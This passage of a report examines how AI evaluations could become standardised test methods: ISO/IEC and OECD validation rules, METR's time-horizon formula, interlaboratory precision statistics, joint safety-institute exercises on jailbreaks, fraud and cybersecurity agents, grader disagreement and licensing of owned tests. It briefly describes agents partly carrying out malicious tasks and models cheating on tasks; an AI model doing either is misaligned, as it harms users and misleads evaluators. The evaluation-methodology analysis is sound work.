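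Under the drafting rules, test methods "should" follow the principles in ISO/IEC 17025 on validation and uncertainty. ISO/IEC uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, so a committee can publish a test method before anybody has validated it. However, an accredited laboratory may find it hard to defend using such a method.

### What the OECD asks of a chemical test

The OECD asks for more evidence before it adopts a chemical test. Its 2005 guidance on validation has two main criteria, relevance and reliability. Relevance means the test's result has a meaningful relationship to the effect regulators care about, such as skin irritation in humans. Reliability means the results can be reproduced over time, both within one laboratory and between several.

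The developer of a test has to explain its scientific basis and regulatory purpose and provide a detailed protocol. Other laboratories then check whether the method is transferable, meaning that people who did not invent it can learn to run it. Participating laboratories test a range of reference chemicals, ideally coded so that nobody knows which result to expect. The OECD also expects the supporting data to be available for independent expert review.

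Much of this would work for AI. A coordinator could send several laboratories the same five models under code names, including one with a known fault, and compare the laboratories' results. Hiding a model's identity would be harder than hiding a chemical's, since a chatbot may reveal its developer if asked. The bigger difficulty is showing that a test is relevant, because toxicologists can often compare a new test with existing data on animals or people, while nobody has a trusted record of which AI models turned out to be dangerous.

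The OECD has good reason to be stricter than ISO and IEC. Its member governments have promised to accept data from the tests it adopts, so a bad test would affect decisions in all of them. Nobody has to use an ISO standard unless a law or contract requires it. If governments agreed to accept one another's AI test results, they would have the same reason to demand a trial between laboratories first.

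### What committees ask for in practice

No rule requires a proposer to give SC 42 evidence of construct validity, but the evidence is useful because a delegate can ask for it in a comment, and the committee has to respond. If several countries find the response unconvincing, they can vote against the draft on technical grounds.

The committee's leaders also have considerable discretion, so a proposal with the chair's enthusiastic support may get further than one with better data. The leaders decide whether there is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. They must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but the opponents have no veto if the attempt fails.

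SC 42 has so far preferred general procedures to named methods, probably partly because International Standards need to be globally relevant. A project should not proceed as an International Standard if committee members don't believe a single solution, with limited options for local differences, could work in major markets. METR's time horizon has an advantage here because software tasks are much the same across countries.

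### METR's time horizon against the checklist

To calculate a time horizon, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success on a task to the time a skilled person needs. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, 50% of tasks equal to it and 33% of tasks twice as long.

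A model's time horizon depends directly on how long people take to do the tasks. If a second laboratory hired people who took 1.5 times as long on every task, the same model with the same successes would get a horizon 1.5 times as long, so METR's 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol would become about 17. Human times vary with experience, since someone who already knows a piece of software can fix it much faster than a newcomer. A standard would have to set the human times along with the tasks, or define exactly who counts as skilled.

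The table combines the demands from ISO, IEC and the OECD into a checklist and applies it to METR's method.

| What a method should show | Who asks for it | METR's method now | What METR would have to add or rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear property and purpose | The drafting rules and the OECD | Clear property, several possible uses | The decision that the result should inform |
| Instructions that outsiders can follow | Required by the drafting rules | Public description, analysis code and some tasks | A full protocol, and access to the private tasks or rules for building equivalent ones |
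| Requirements that others can verify | Required by the drafting rules | Cheating counts as failure, but detecting it takes judgement | Written criteria for cheating and elicitation |
| Neutrality between testers | Required, even for adoption | Depends on access from the developer | A list of the access every tester needs |
| Equipment that others can match | The drafting rules | METR chooses the harness | Required features, or a reference score |
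| Evidence of relevance | Recommended by the drafting rules, expected by the OECD | Incomplete | A comparison with performance on real work |
| Agreement between laboratories | The OECD | Apparently no interlaboratory trial | A trial with the same models and tasks |
| Adequate accuracy | The drafting rules | Published intervals, some very wide | Longer tasks, or a limit on the range laboratories may report |
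| Data open to independent review | The OECD | Partly open | Reviewers' access to the private tasks |

The calculation is close to ready, since another laboratory can already apply the formula to its own data. The tasks are a much bigger obstacle. METR keeps most of them secret so that models can't learn the answers, which also prevents other laboratories from running them. If the standard required laboratories to write their own tasks, somebody would have to show that the different sets gave similar horizons.

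METR's rule on cheating also needs more detail. A committee could require two reviewers to examine successful attempts separately. It could also give them examples of forbidden shortcuts and specify what happens when they disagree. These requirements would be verifiable, but they would make the test more expensive, especially on long tasks, where the record of a single attempt can be enormous.

Whether a method is accurate enough depends on its use. METR's interval for the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol is 5 to 40 hours. If a regulator required extra safeguards above four hours, it would be fairly clear that the model needed them. If the threshold were ten hours, it would be unclear, because the interval includes values on both sides. This uncertainty could be acceptable in a document that only covered how laboratories should calculate and report a time horizon, but not in one used to support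 a pass or fail decision.

The quick adoption process would therefore be a poor choice for the whole method, because delegates could easily find something that needed immediate changes. METR would do better to separate the tasks from the rest of the method and propose only the calculation and the report as a Technical Specification, through a national body. The working group could then pause the project's timetable while several laboratories tried the method on the same models.

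## How closely must different laboratories agree?

Two laboratories that run the same test on the same chatbot will rarely get exactly the same figure. ISO's *Precision of test methods* (1986) attributes such differences to "unavoidable random errors inherent in every test procedure". To tell whether a difference is meaningful, people need to know how much laboratories usually differ. An interlaboratory study measures this. Several laboratories each run the same method on the same system several times, and a statistician works out how much of the variation arises within laboratories and how much between them.

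### How an interlaboratory study works

The usual guide is the ISO 5725 series, which divides accuracy into trueness and precision. Trueness is how close the average of many results comes to the true or accepted value, and precision is how close the results are to one another. The series' basic method, set out in ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), measures only precision.

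Every laboratory tests the same samples the same number of times. The total variance then splits into two parts:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the standard deviation of repeated results within a laboratory, s_L is the standard deviation between laboratories, and s_R is the standard deviation of single results from different laboratories. The difference between two results has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single result. Since 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, and 1.96 × √2 is about 2.8, 95% of pairs of results from one laboratory should differ by no more than 2.8 s_r, the repeatability limit. The equivalent for single results from two laboratories is the reproducibility limit, 2.8 s_R.

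The statistician also checks for outliers. Cochran's test finds laboratories whose own results vary unusually widely, and Grubbs' tests find laboratories whose averages are far from the rest. In tests of AI systems, a committee should be careful about discarding outliers. A laboratory that reports an unusually high rate of harmful answers may have misread the instructions, but it may also be the only one that elicited the behaviour well.

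ISO intends the basic method for procedures that are already standardised and regularly used in several laboratories, which excludes most behavioural tests. An AI study would probably need a trial round to find gaps in the instructions and a second round to measure the spread of results.

### An example with five laboratories

Suppose five laboratories each put the same 12,000 prompts to one chatbot three times. They choose their own graders and settings. The numbers are invented:

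| Laboratory | Average rate of harmful answers | Result with a 5.5% pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2% | Pass |
| B | 6.0% | Fail |
| C | 5.0% | Pass |
| D | 7.2% | Fail |
| E | 4.6% | Pass |

Within each laboratory, the three runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, so s_r = 0.2. The five averages have a mean of 5.4% and a variance of 1.46. A little of that variance is random error left over from averaging only three runs, so the statistician subtracts it:

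s_L² = 1.46 − 0.2²/3 ≈ 1.447

s_R² = 0.2² + 1.447 ≈ 1.487, so s_R ≈ 1.22

The repeatability limit is 0.56 points and the reproducibility limit is about 3.4 points. Laboratory A could repeat its test many times and get about 4.2% each time, while Laboratory D could repeat its own and get about 7.2%. Each could reasonably consider its result very stable.

Even if the laboratories used so many prompts that s_r fell to zero, the reproducibility limit would only fall from 3.41 to 3.37 points. If they instead all used the same grader and settings, and this cut s_L to 0.3, the limit would fall to about 1.0.

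Five laboratories give only a rough estimate of the spread. If laboratory averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the reproducibility limit in this example runs from about 2 to 10 points. An ISO annex covers how many laboratories a study needs.

### How much agreement is enough

How closely laboratories must agree depends on the decision their results will support. The AI Security Institute reports that INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation, advises evaluators with limited resources to start by asking which decision their work will inform and what results would change it. These questions are also a good way to set a target for agreement between laboratories.

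Imagine that a regulator wants chatbots to average no more than 5.5% harmful answers across laboratories, and will accept a 5% risk of passing one that is exactly at this limit. If developers submit a single result from one laboratory, that result has to be below 5.5 − 1.645 s_R:

| | Laboratories choose their own graders and settings | Shared grader and settings |
|---|---|---|
| s_R | 1.22 points | 0.36 points |
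| Highest result that passes | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that a chatbot averaging 4.5% passes | 20% | 87% |

The regulator gets the same protection in both cases, but in the first case most developers with an acceptable chatbot would fail. They could make their chatbots safer than the rule requires or pay several laboratories and average the results, but a shared method would be cheaper.

A buyer comparing two chatbots can avoid much of the problem by sending both to one laboratory. If its grader adds two points to every chatbot's rate, the difference between the two stays the same. However, a grader can be stricter with one chatbot than with another, which is why a change of grader could reverse the order of Llama-2 and Llama-3. An interlaboratory study should therefore include several systems.

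### The joint testing exercises

The closest equivalents come from the government institutes in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examined each member's role, counts three published joint exercises and found none after July 2025. The first was a pilot in November 2024, led by the US, UK and Singaporean institutes. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls it a "proof-of-concept" on one model.

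The second exercise tested safeguards in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The third exercise tested agents, as reported in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered cybersecurity.

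| | Multilingual safeguards | Fraud and leaks | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models, one with open weights | Two unnamed open models, E and F |
| Languages | 10 | 9 | Not a variable |
| Size | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language | 119 tasks, 10 attempts each |
| Who ran the models | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office |
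| Average result | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable | About 46% and 23% of tasks passed | Much lower success on one benchmark than on the other |
| Disagreement between AI and human graders | Up to 18.9% of answers | 15–36% with one AI grader, 23–41% with the other | Not measured, since each task has a fixed answer to find |

None of the three followed the ISO design. In the multilingual exercise and the fraud strand, Singapore produced the main set of answers and the other institutes mostly graded them in their own languages. We can therefore learn a lot about graders from these exercises, but much less about how results vary when different laboratories run the whole test. Japan and Australia, however, repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings and slightly different computing environments, which comes closer to an interlaboratory study.

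Most results also came from a single run. Vij and colleagues report that three runs in English and two in Japanese were "sufficiently consistent", which a reader can't compare with a repeatability limit. In the fraud strand, which had 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, a difference of up to 11 percentage points between two runs by the same laboratory could be random variation. Seah and colleagues sensibly gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures.

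### Why graders disagree

In the multilingual exercise, the AI grader and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Answers on which the AI grader and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

These differences are large compared with the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. In every language, both models' results were within about 10–15% of their English results. If all the disagreements in Japanese went in one direction, the choice of grader would affect the results more than the choice of language.

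The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, the user had a lock of hair from a man identified by name and address, and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and recommended consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning. The human annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to endorse the idea.

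Human and AI graders also disagreed about how to score agents. Some agents started a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question. Humans counted this as a failure because the agent had done part of the harm, while some AI graders counted it as a pass because the agent hadn't finished. The AI graders also sometimes misread the task. For example, they classified a user's request to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account as benign.

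France found a simple way to remove that second kind of error. The original instructions asked the AI grader to decide whether each task was malicious before judging what the agent did, although the testers already knew the answer. France wrote instructions without this question and tried them on a model it hosted itself.

The human labels had problems too. Annotators in the multilingual exercise occasionally changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few reviewers. In the fraud strand, some annotators marked difficult cases as "not applicable" while others forced themselves to choose pass or fail. The pass rate is passes divided by all tasks, so marking a case "not applicable" instead of "pass" lowers the model's score.

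Sometimes the right answer depends on where the annotator lives. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese, but its annotators judged the answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A standard would have to specify which country's law applies, or leave such prompts out.

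The exercises can't separate all these causes, because each institute graded its own languages. The high figure for Japanese could come from the language, the translations or the annotators. In the fraud strand, Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English labels, which allowed some comparison between annotators. A better design would have every institute generate answers in a common language and grade a sample of everyone else's. This would show whether laboratories differ because they get different answers from the model or because they grade the same answers differently.

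### When a shared grader is wrong

Giving every laboratory the same grader is probably the quickest way to make their results agree. But the grader's mistakes will then affect all of them in the same way. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers 8% of the time, often after a warning. The shared grader catches 60% of these answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The average measured rate is

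0.60 × 8% + 0.005 × 92% ≈ 5.3%.

All the laboratories would report about 5.3%, and most would pass the chatbot at a 5.5% pass mark. An interlaboratory study would find excellent precision, because it compares the laboratories only with one another. If the laboratories used several graders, their results would differ more, but that might alert somebody to the problem.

The exercises suggest this risk is realistic. Seah and colleagues found that two AI graders tended to be more lenient than humans, although both were stricter in Mandarin. A committee couldn't correct for this by adjusting every score by the same amount, because the size and even the direction of the error vary with the language.

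To check trueness, the laboratories need reference labels. People from several institutes could independently grade a random sample of answers, then discuss the difficult ones and agree on labels. The laboratories could then estimate how many harmful answers the shared grader misses in each language and for each type of harm. This is expensive, but one panel could serve every laboratory. The annotators should not see the AI grader's verdicts before they grade. In the third exercise, the organisers kept those verdicts out of the main annotation sheet after feedback from the previous round. If the AI grader had influenced annotators in the multilingual exercise, its true error rate would be higher than the reported disagreement.

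### Settings that seem the same

The cybersecurity strand is the best source on differences in settings. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that its AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests. The institutes began with a common baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the same programming tools. They then changed one setting at a time. The tasks, drawn from Cybench and the easier Intercode collection, required the agent to find hidden text by breaking into or decoding something.

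When the institutes raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried about 142% more distinct commands on Intercode, but its average score fell by about 39%. Model F's success hardly changed. (The closing summary in the exercise's report swaps the two models.) Two other settings restricted Model F, but not Model E, to its more likely next words, and Seah and colleagues think this explains the difference. So two laboratories could report the same temperature and still be running different tests.

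Some settings matter less once they are high enough. Doubling Model E's token limit on Cybench to 5 million produced almost no additional successes, even though the model had used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Similarly, the uncertainty in the success rate stopped falling after about five attempts per task. Instead of setting one number for all models, a standard could require laboratories to increase such limits until the score stops improving. Laboratories would then have to find that point for each new model, because a more capable one might well make use of the extra tokens.

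The computing environment can also affect the result. Both models failed one Intercode task in all ten attempts. The transcripts showed that an agent couldn't download a file it needed because the test environment failed to find the website, although the file opened in a web browser. A laboratory with a different network setup might have scored higher on the same task. In another task, the instructions named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

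A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The environment may not have caused all those failures, since the agents could still have solved the tasks in other ways. But the results suggest that laboratories should run a known solution to every task on their own equipment before they test a model.

### Statistical models for test results

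The ISO method assumes that results are roughly normally distributed, which can be a poor approximation for a small set of tasks or a success rate close to zero. AI evaluators have therefore started to use models designed for successes and failures, such as the mixed models that NIST recommends. For the cybersecurity strand, the institutes used HiBayES, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. In simplified form, it estimates

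log-odds of success = overall level + effect of the task + effect of the AI model + effect of the settings,

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The model is hierarchical, which means that tasks belong to benchmarks and each estimate can borrow information from related ones. It is also Bayesian, so the statistician starts with a rough assumption about each effect and updates it with the data. The version that fitted best allowed the success rate to vary more than it would if every attempt at a task were like the toss of the same coin.

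This let the institutes estimate all the effects together. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the agent's prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, while a higher temperature reduced Model E's success.

The best-fitting version had no term for the laboratory. Adding one would be an obvious extension, since three institutes ran the same baseline, and it would give a counterpart to s_L. But outside the baseline the institutes changed different settings, so a laboratory's effect would be hard to separate from that of its settings. Three laboratories are also too few to estimate the spread between them well.

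A model of this kind also shows why one reproducibility limit may not suit every chatbot. In the earlier example, the laboratories' results had a standard deviation of 1.2 points around an average of 5.4%. If results for a chatbot that averaged 50% differed by the same amount on the log-odds scale, the standard deviation would be about 6 points. Before publishing a limit, a committee should apply ISO's procedure for relating precision to the average result, using several chatbots with low and high rates of harmful answers.

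### Systems that change during the study

The coordinator of a chemical study can divide one batch into identical bottles and send one to each laboratory. ISO (2020) specified that the material should be homogeneous, or that the study's precision figures should be able to include the effects of any differences in the material. A chatbot that laboratories reach over the internet may not be homogeneous, because its developer can change the model or its safeguards without changing the name. Some systems could also change by themselves, since machine-learning models can in principle adapt to new data and respond differently over time (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025, *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*).

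Suppose Laboratory A tests a chatbot on Monday and gets 6%. The developer improves the safeguards on Wednesday, and Laboratory B gets 5% on Friday. Both results may be correct, but the study would count the difference as disagreement between laboratories.

The simplest remedy is to use models with public weights, because every laboratory can check that it has an identical copy of the file. Laboratories still need to run it with the same software and the same level of compression. A model with public weights may also be a poor substitute for the product that a regulator cares about. For a hosted chatbot, the developer could agree to freeze a version, and all the laboratories could test it in the same week. The first laboratory could repeat its test at the end. Each laboratory could also test a fixed public model alongside the chatbot. If the public model's score stayed the same while the chatbot's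 score changed, a change in the chatbot would be the more likely cause.

An AI grader can also change during a study, particularly if its weights are private, as they were for one of the two graders in the fraud strand. Laboratories can avoid this by saving the answers and grading them all together at the end. That wouldn't keep human annotators consistent, because they might become stricter or more tired over thousands of answers. Mixing some previously graded answers into each batch would help to detect these changes.

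### The UK's Centre for AI Measurement

The UK has funded its national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), to work on problems like these. NPL announced on 29 January 2026 that it would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the contract is worth £10.5 million before tax and runs for an estimated four years from April 2026. The Centre is to help create new testing tools, research good evaluation practice, especially for highly capable systems, support companies that develop assurance products, and coordinate knowledge sharing, including with partners abroad.

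In September, the Centre asked for evidence to help it decide which testing problems to address first. It wanted to hear from buyers and regulators as well as developers and testing companies (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). NPL set the launch for 10 November, with a talk on AI measurement protocols in action, and promised "more robust, repeatable and comparable" approaches (*Centre for AI Measurement official launch*).

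The contract doesn't specifically mention an interlaboratory study, though the research programme could include one. NPL would be a good coordinator because measurement is its main business and it doesn't sell the models under test. It could start by keeping a public model and a set of carefully graded answers as references, and inviting other laboratories to test themselves against both.

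## On what terms can a standard include a method that somebody owns?

A laboratory can take part in an interlaboratory study, or follow a standard, only if it may legally use the test. ISO and IEC have detailed rules for patented technology in standards, but patents cover little of what people own in an AI test. The OECD's rules for chemical tests cover more kinds of ownership. Experience in medicine shows what can go wrong when an owner starts to charge for a test already in wide use.

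### What somebody can own in a test

Suppose a company called Calder sells SafeReply, a test for harmful answers. The test consists of 2,000 prompts, a harness, a new procedure for choosing follow-up prompts, and a grader. Calder built everything except the grader, which is a commercial language model that another company hosts.

| Part of SafeReply | Usual form of control | What a laboratory can't do without consent |
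|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Copyright, and in the EU also database right | Copy the prompts or a substantial part of the collection |
| Harness | Copyright and a software licence | Copy or change the code, except as the licence allows |
| Follow-up procedure | Patent | Use the procedure, even with its own code |
| The name "SafeReply" | Trademark | Sell its own test under that name |
| Grader | Contract with the company that hosts it | Use the model at all |

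Copyright covers the wording of Calder's prompts but not the idea of asking a chatbot for a phishing website, so a rival can write 2,000 new prompts on the same subjects. A patent is stronger, because it can block a rival who invented the same procedure independently. But the OECD's *Guiding Principles on Good Practices for the Availability/Distribution of Protected Elements* (2019) point out that there is no worldwide patent. A laboratory in one country may therefore need a licence that one elsewhere doesn't. A patent would at least make the procedure public, because Calder would have to describe it in the application well enough for a skilled person to use it.

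The contract for the grader gives laboratories the least security, since the host could raise the price, forbid some uses or retire the model.

The OECD calls any part of a test that the public can't use without the rights holder's consent a "protected element". Its list includes trade secrets and restrictions on commercial use. For example, if a university releases a harness free of charge but only for research, a laboratory that charges its clients can't use it.

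### The patent policy of ISO, IEC and ITU

ISO, IEC and ITU have a common patent policy, which ISO says its Council approved in March 2006. The policy's only objective, in the text ITU publishes, is that everybody should be able to use a patent embodied in a standard "without undue constraints".

Anyone who takes part in writing a standard should disclose the relevant patents they know about, including other people's, as early as possible. The patent holder then files a form and chooses one of three options:

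| Option | What the patent holder declares |
|---|---|
| 1 | It will license the patent free of charge |
| 2 | It will license the patent on reasonable terms, which may include a fee |
| 3 | It will do neither |

Under the first two options, the holder has to offer licences worldwide to any number of applicants, without discrimination. If the holder chooses the third, the standard must not include anything that depends on the patent.

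A free licence can still have conditions. IEC, ISO and ITU's *Guidelines for Implementation of the Common Patent Policy for ITU-T/ITU-R/ISO/IEC* (2018) allow a patent holder to require a signed agreement on matters such as the permitted field of use. The holder can also insist on reciprocity, so Calder could refuse a licence to a laboratory that wouldn't license its own essential patents in return. The promise to license is hard to withdraw, because a holder can replace its declaration only with one that is more favourable to users. A holder that sells the patent must also include the promise in the terms of sale. ITU (2022) has since posted a newer edition, which patent holders should check before they file.

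Under the ISO/IEC procedural rules, a committee may include patented technology only in exceptional situations, for technical reasons. Unless their governing boards authorise it, ISO and IEC can't publish the document until every identified patent holder has filed a statement promising to negotiate licences on reasonable terms. If it later turns out that users can't get licences on those terms, the document goes back to the committee.

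The promise made under these rules doesn't set a price. Calder could choose the second option and ask for €50,000 a year, and the committee would not be allowed to take a position on whether that was reasonable. The parties negotiate outside the standards bodies and may end up in court if they disagree. Participants also don't have to search for patents, and a company outside the committee may hold one that nobody has mentioned. The foreword to *ISO/IEC 17007* (2026) warns of this possibility, although ISO and IEC had received no notice of any patent needed to implement the document.

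The bigger problem for AI tests is that the policy covers only patents and similar rights in inventions, and only those that a user of the standard can't avoid. Calder could license its follow-up procedure for free, charge €100,000 a year for the prompts, and still comply. The policy would also do nothing to keep the grader available.

A patent holder's declaration covers identical national versions of an ISO or IEC document, but not altered ones. If a country adopted an international test method and changed the procedure to suit its own law, laboratories there could not rely on Calder's original promise. This is a reason to put national pass marks in a separate document and leave the test method unchanged.

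### Copyright and trade names in an ISO document

Copyright rules are much looser than patent rules. ISO and IEC own the copyright in the standards they publish. Under their procedural rules, a contributor should let them reproduce and circulate its material, but keeps the right to use the original elsewhere. Contributors often agree to this without signing anything.

Printing SafeReply's prompts in the standard would therefore not make them free to use. ISO and IEC's *Copyright* (2020) forbids people to use parts of a standard in software without permission, and loading the prompts into a harness appears to count as such use. A laboratory that bought the standard could still need permission to run its 2,000 prompts. Keeping the prompts in a separate collection with a clear licence would be simpler, but the patent policy wouldn't cover the terms of that licence, so the committee would have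 to get a separate promise from Calder.

Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules, a standard should describe a product instead of using its trade name. If only one suitable product is available, the standard may name it, with a note that the name is for readers' convenience and is not an endorsement. The usual note also allows equivalent products that lead to the same results. A committee would therefore give SafeReply a descriptive title, such as "adaptive test of harmful answers", and describe what the grader must do.

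The exception for equivalent products would be hard to apply to graders, because changing the grader can change which chatbot looks safer, as it did with Llama-2 and Llama-3.

### The OECD's principles, applied to SafeReply

The OECD had to deal with ownership when toxicologists began to replace animal tests with tests on cells, because companies often own the cell lines, reagents or software that the new tests need. According to OECD (2018), the national coordinators of its test guidelines had to decide in 2016 and 2017 whether to accept tests with a single supplier that dominated the market. A workshop with 24 participants in September 2017 led to principles that the OECD published in 2019 and amended slightly in 2021.

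Whoever proposes a test has to disclose its protected elements at the start, with the type of right and how laboratories can get access. The proposal form also has questions about patent searches and licence agreements. Calder would have to list every row of the table above, including the grader owned by another company. If it withheld information as a trade secret, the OECD might not accept the project.

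Calder would then make a FRAND declaration, a promise to license the protected elements on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The promise covers all users, including laboratories that sell testing services, and has to bind anyone who later buys the rights. Calder would also have to offer licences to developers of similar tests, so it couldn't reserve the follow-up procedure for its own products.

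"Non-discriminatory" means Calder must treat "similarly situated" customers alike. It could perhaps charge a large laboratory and a small charity different fees, but it couldn't refuse a laboratory because it competes with Calder's own testing service.

The grader is a problem because the OECD expects FRAND terms for elements that third parties own, too. A company that hosts a model for thousands of customers has little reason to make a lasting promise of such terms to a few testing laboratories. Calder might have to switch to a grader with public weights and a licence that allows permanent use.

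Under the OECD's principle, the value of a licence should not include anything that results from the decision to put the protected element into the guideline. Suppose that, before any standard exists, SafeReply saves a laboratory €3,000 per test compared with the best alternative. Calder can't charge much more than €3,000 per test, because laboratories would switch to the alternative. Then a regulator decides to accept only SafeReply. A laboratory that makes €10,000 on each test before paying for the licence would now pay almost €10,000 to avoid losing the work. About €7,000 of that comes from the regulator's decision rather than Calder's invention, so the principle excludes it.

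The principle is harder to apply if Calder wrote SafeReply for the regulator and nobody else wants it, because there is then no earlier price to compare. The OECD suggests alternatives for such cases, such as comparing the importance of the protected element with that of the other contributions to the guideline. That leaves a lot of room for argument, especially as the OECD also wants fees high enough to encourage further inventions.

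The form of the fee matters as well. Licences should not include large base fees or large upfront payments, because these keep small laboratories out. With an upfront fee of €50,000 and a further €500 per test, the average cost would be:

| Tests in the first year | Average licence cost per test |
|---|---|
| 10 | €5,500 |
| 200 | €750 |

The OECD prefers fees that depend on turnover or the number of tests. At a flat €1,000 per test, a new laboratory would pay the same rate as an established one.

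Participants in the 2017 workshop considered asking developers to disclose their prices. They concluded that a developer would struggle to give a price range in its first proposal, because prices are commercially sensitive and the market for the test is still unclear. They thought it would be easier at the end of validation. A committee could therefore ask Calder for its fee after the interlaboratory trial but before the final vote, while the committee could still choose another test.

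**Performance standards.** FRAND terms limit what a monopolist can charge, whereas performance standards let competitors enter the market. A performance standard sets out what a different test has to achieve to count as equivalent to the validated one. It has three elements, which could translate to AI like this:

| In a chemical test | In a test like SafeReply |
|---|---|
| Essential components of the method | The definition of harm, the topics to cover and the number of attempts |
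| A minimum list of reference chemicals | Several models with agreed rates of harmful answers |
| Required accuracy and reliability | The largest acceptable error on those models, and the largest acceptable spread between runs and laboratories |

A rival could then write its own prompts, use its own grader and show that it meets the requirements. The agreed rates should come from careful human grading, because a rival that had to match SafeReply's scores would have to copy SafeReply's mistakes. The reference models would also need to be replaced regularly, because a rival could tune its test until it gave the right figures for five old models, and the test might still miss harmful answers from a new one.

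Broad patents can make performance standards useless. The workshop discussed patents that cover the biological effect to be measured, which leave competitors no other way to measure it. If Calder somehow held a patent on using one language model to grade another's answers for harm, almost every practical alternative to SafeReply would infringe it. A committee should check for such patents before it adopts the test.

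The OECD can suspend a project or cancel a guideline if the owner hides protected elements or restricts access to them. However, it doesn't check whether individual licences are fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND), so it relies on people to report problems. Workshop participants expected national courts and competition law to deal with real abuse. They also had the impression that most developers behave well, which may be true, but their impression isn't strong evidence.

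Cancellation would harm laboratories as well as Calder, since those that had trained staff and bought licences would lose a recognised test. The threat is therefore more credible if a second test is already available. A committee could also protect laboratories through escrow, in which an independent agent holds a copy of the software. The OECD says source-code escrow is common in licence agreements. If the grader were Calder's own model, the agent could hold its weights and release them to laboratories if Calder went bankrupt or stopped hosting it.

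### When clinical tests stopped being free

Marshal Folstein and colleagues created the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) in 1975. It takes five to ten minutes and assesses memory and other mental abilities. *45 Years of the mini-mental state examination (MMSE)* describes it as the most widely used standardised cognitive test in clinical settings. Doctors around the world translated it and used it routinely.

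In 2010, 35 years after the test appeared, the company with the exclusive licence began to assert its rights. *Review of brief cognitive tests for patients with suspected dementia* identifies the company as Psychological Assessment Resources (PAR) and gives the price as $1.23 per test. A memory clinic that gave 5,000 tests a year would pay $6,150. Many hospitals in rich countries could afford that, but the charge is a bigger problem for a health service that relies on cheap photocopies.

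The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) was an obvious alternative for some doctors, but its owner began to assert rights in 2019 and wanted users to renew their accreditation every two years through paid online training. *Cultural modification of neuropsychiatric assessment* concludes that these changes made both tests unfeasible for publicly funded health services in most low- and middle-income countries, and perhaps in most countries. Group agreements for the MoCA are possible, and the article reports no known legal attempt to enforce the test's conditions.

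The article gives an expert judgement and doesn't count how many clinics stopped using the tests. The MMSE was still the most widely used brief test when the review of dementia tests reported the new fee, but the review considered it a good time to look for alternatives. It found that the Hopkins Verbal Learning Test had better measurement properties and took less than ten minutes. *Cognitive Assessment Tools Recommended in Geriatric Oncology Guidelines* also warns that cost and accessibility may limit organisations' use of the MMSE.

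The MMSE's fee could have done harm even though the test stayed popular. Clinics with years of results from one test can't easily compare them with scores from another, so they may keep paying even when a better test exists. AI laboratories would have the same problem if they had tested dozens of models with SafeReply. The best time to agree on licence terms is therefore before a test becomes popular. The MMSE's early users had no committee to do this for them, and neither do AI researchers who adopt datasets from one another.

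Copyright can also cause trouble for published research. In *Correction*, Moret-Tatay, Iborra-Marmolejo and colleagues (2024) reported that their earlier paper had used an unauthorised Spanish version of the MMSE. PAR gave permission retrospectively, and the correction did not affect the paper's results.

The Morisky Medication Adherence Scale, a short questionnaire about whether patients take their medicines, led to more serious disputes, which Adam Marcus and Ivan Oransky described in *Pay up or retract?*, a 2017 article in *Science*. The scale's creator, Donald Morisky, demanded payment from researchers who had used it without a licence, and some papers were retracted for lack of permission. Such retractions can remove sound data from the literature.

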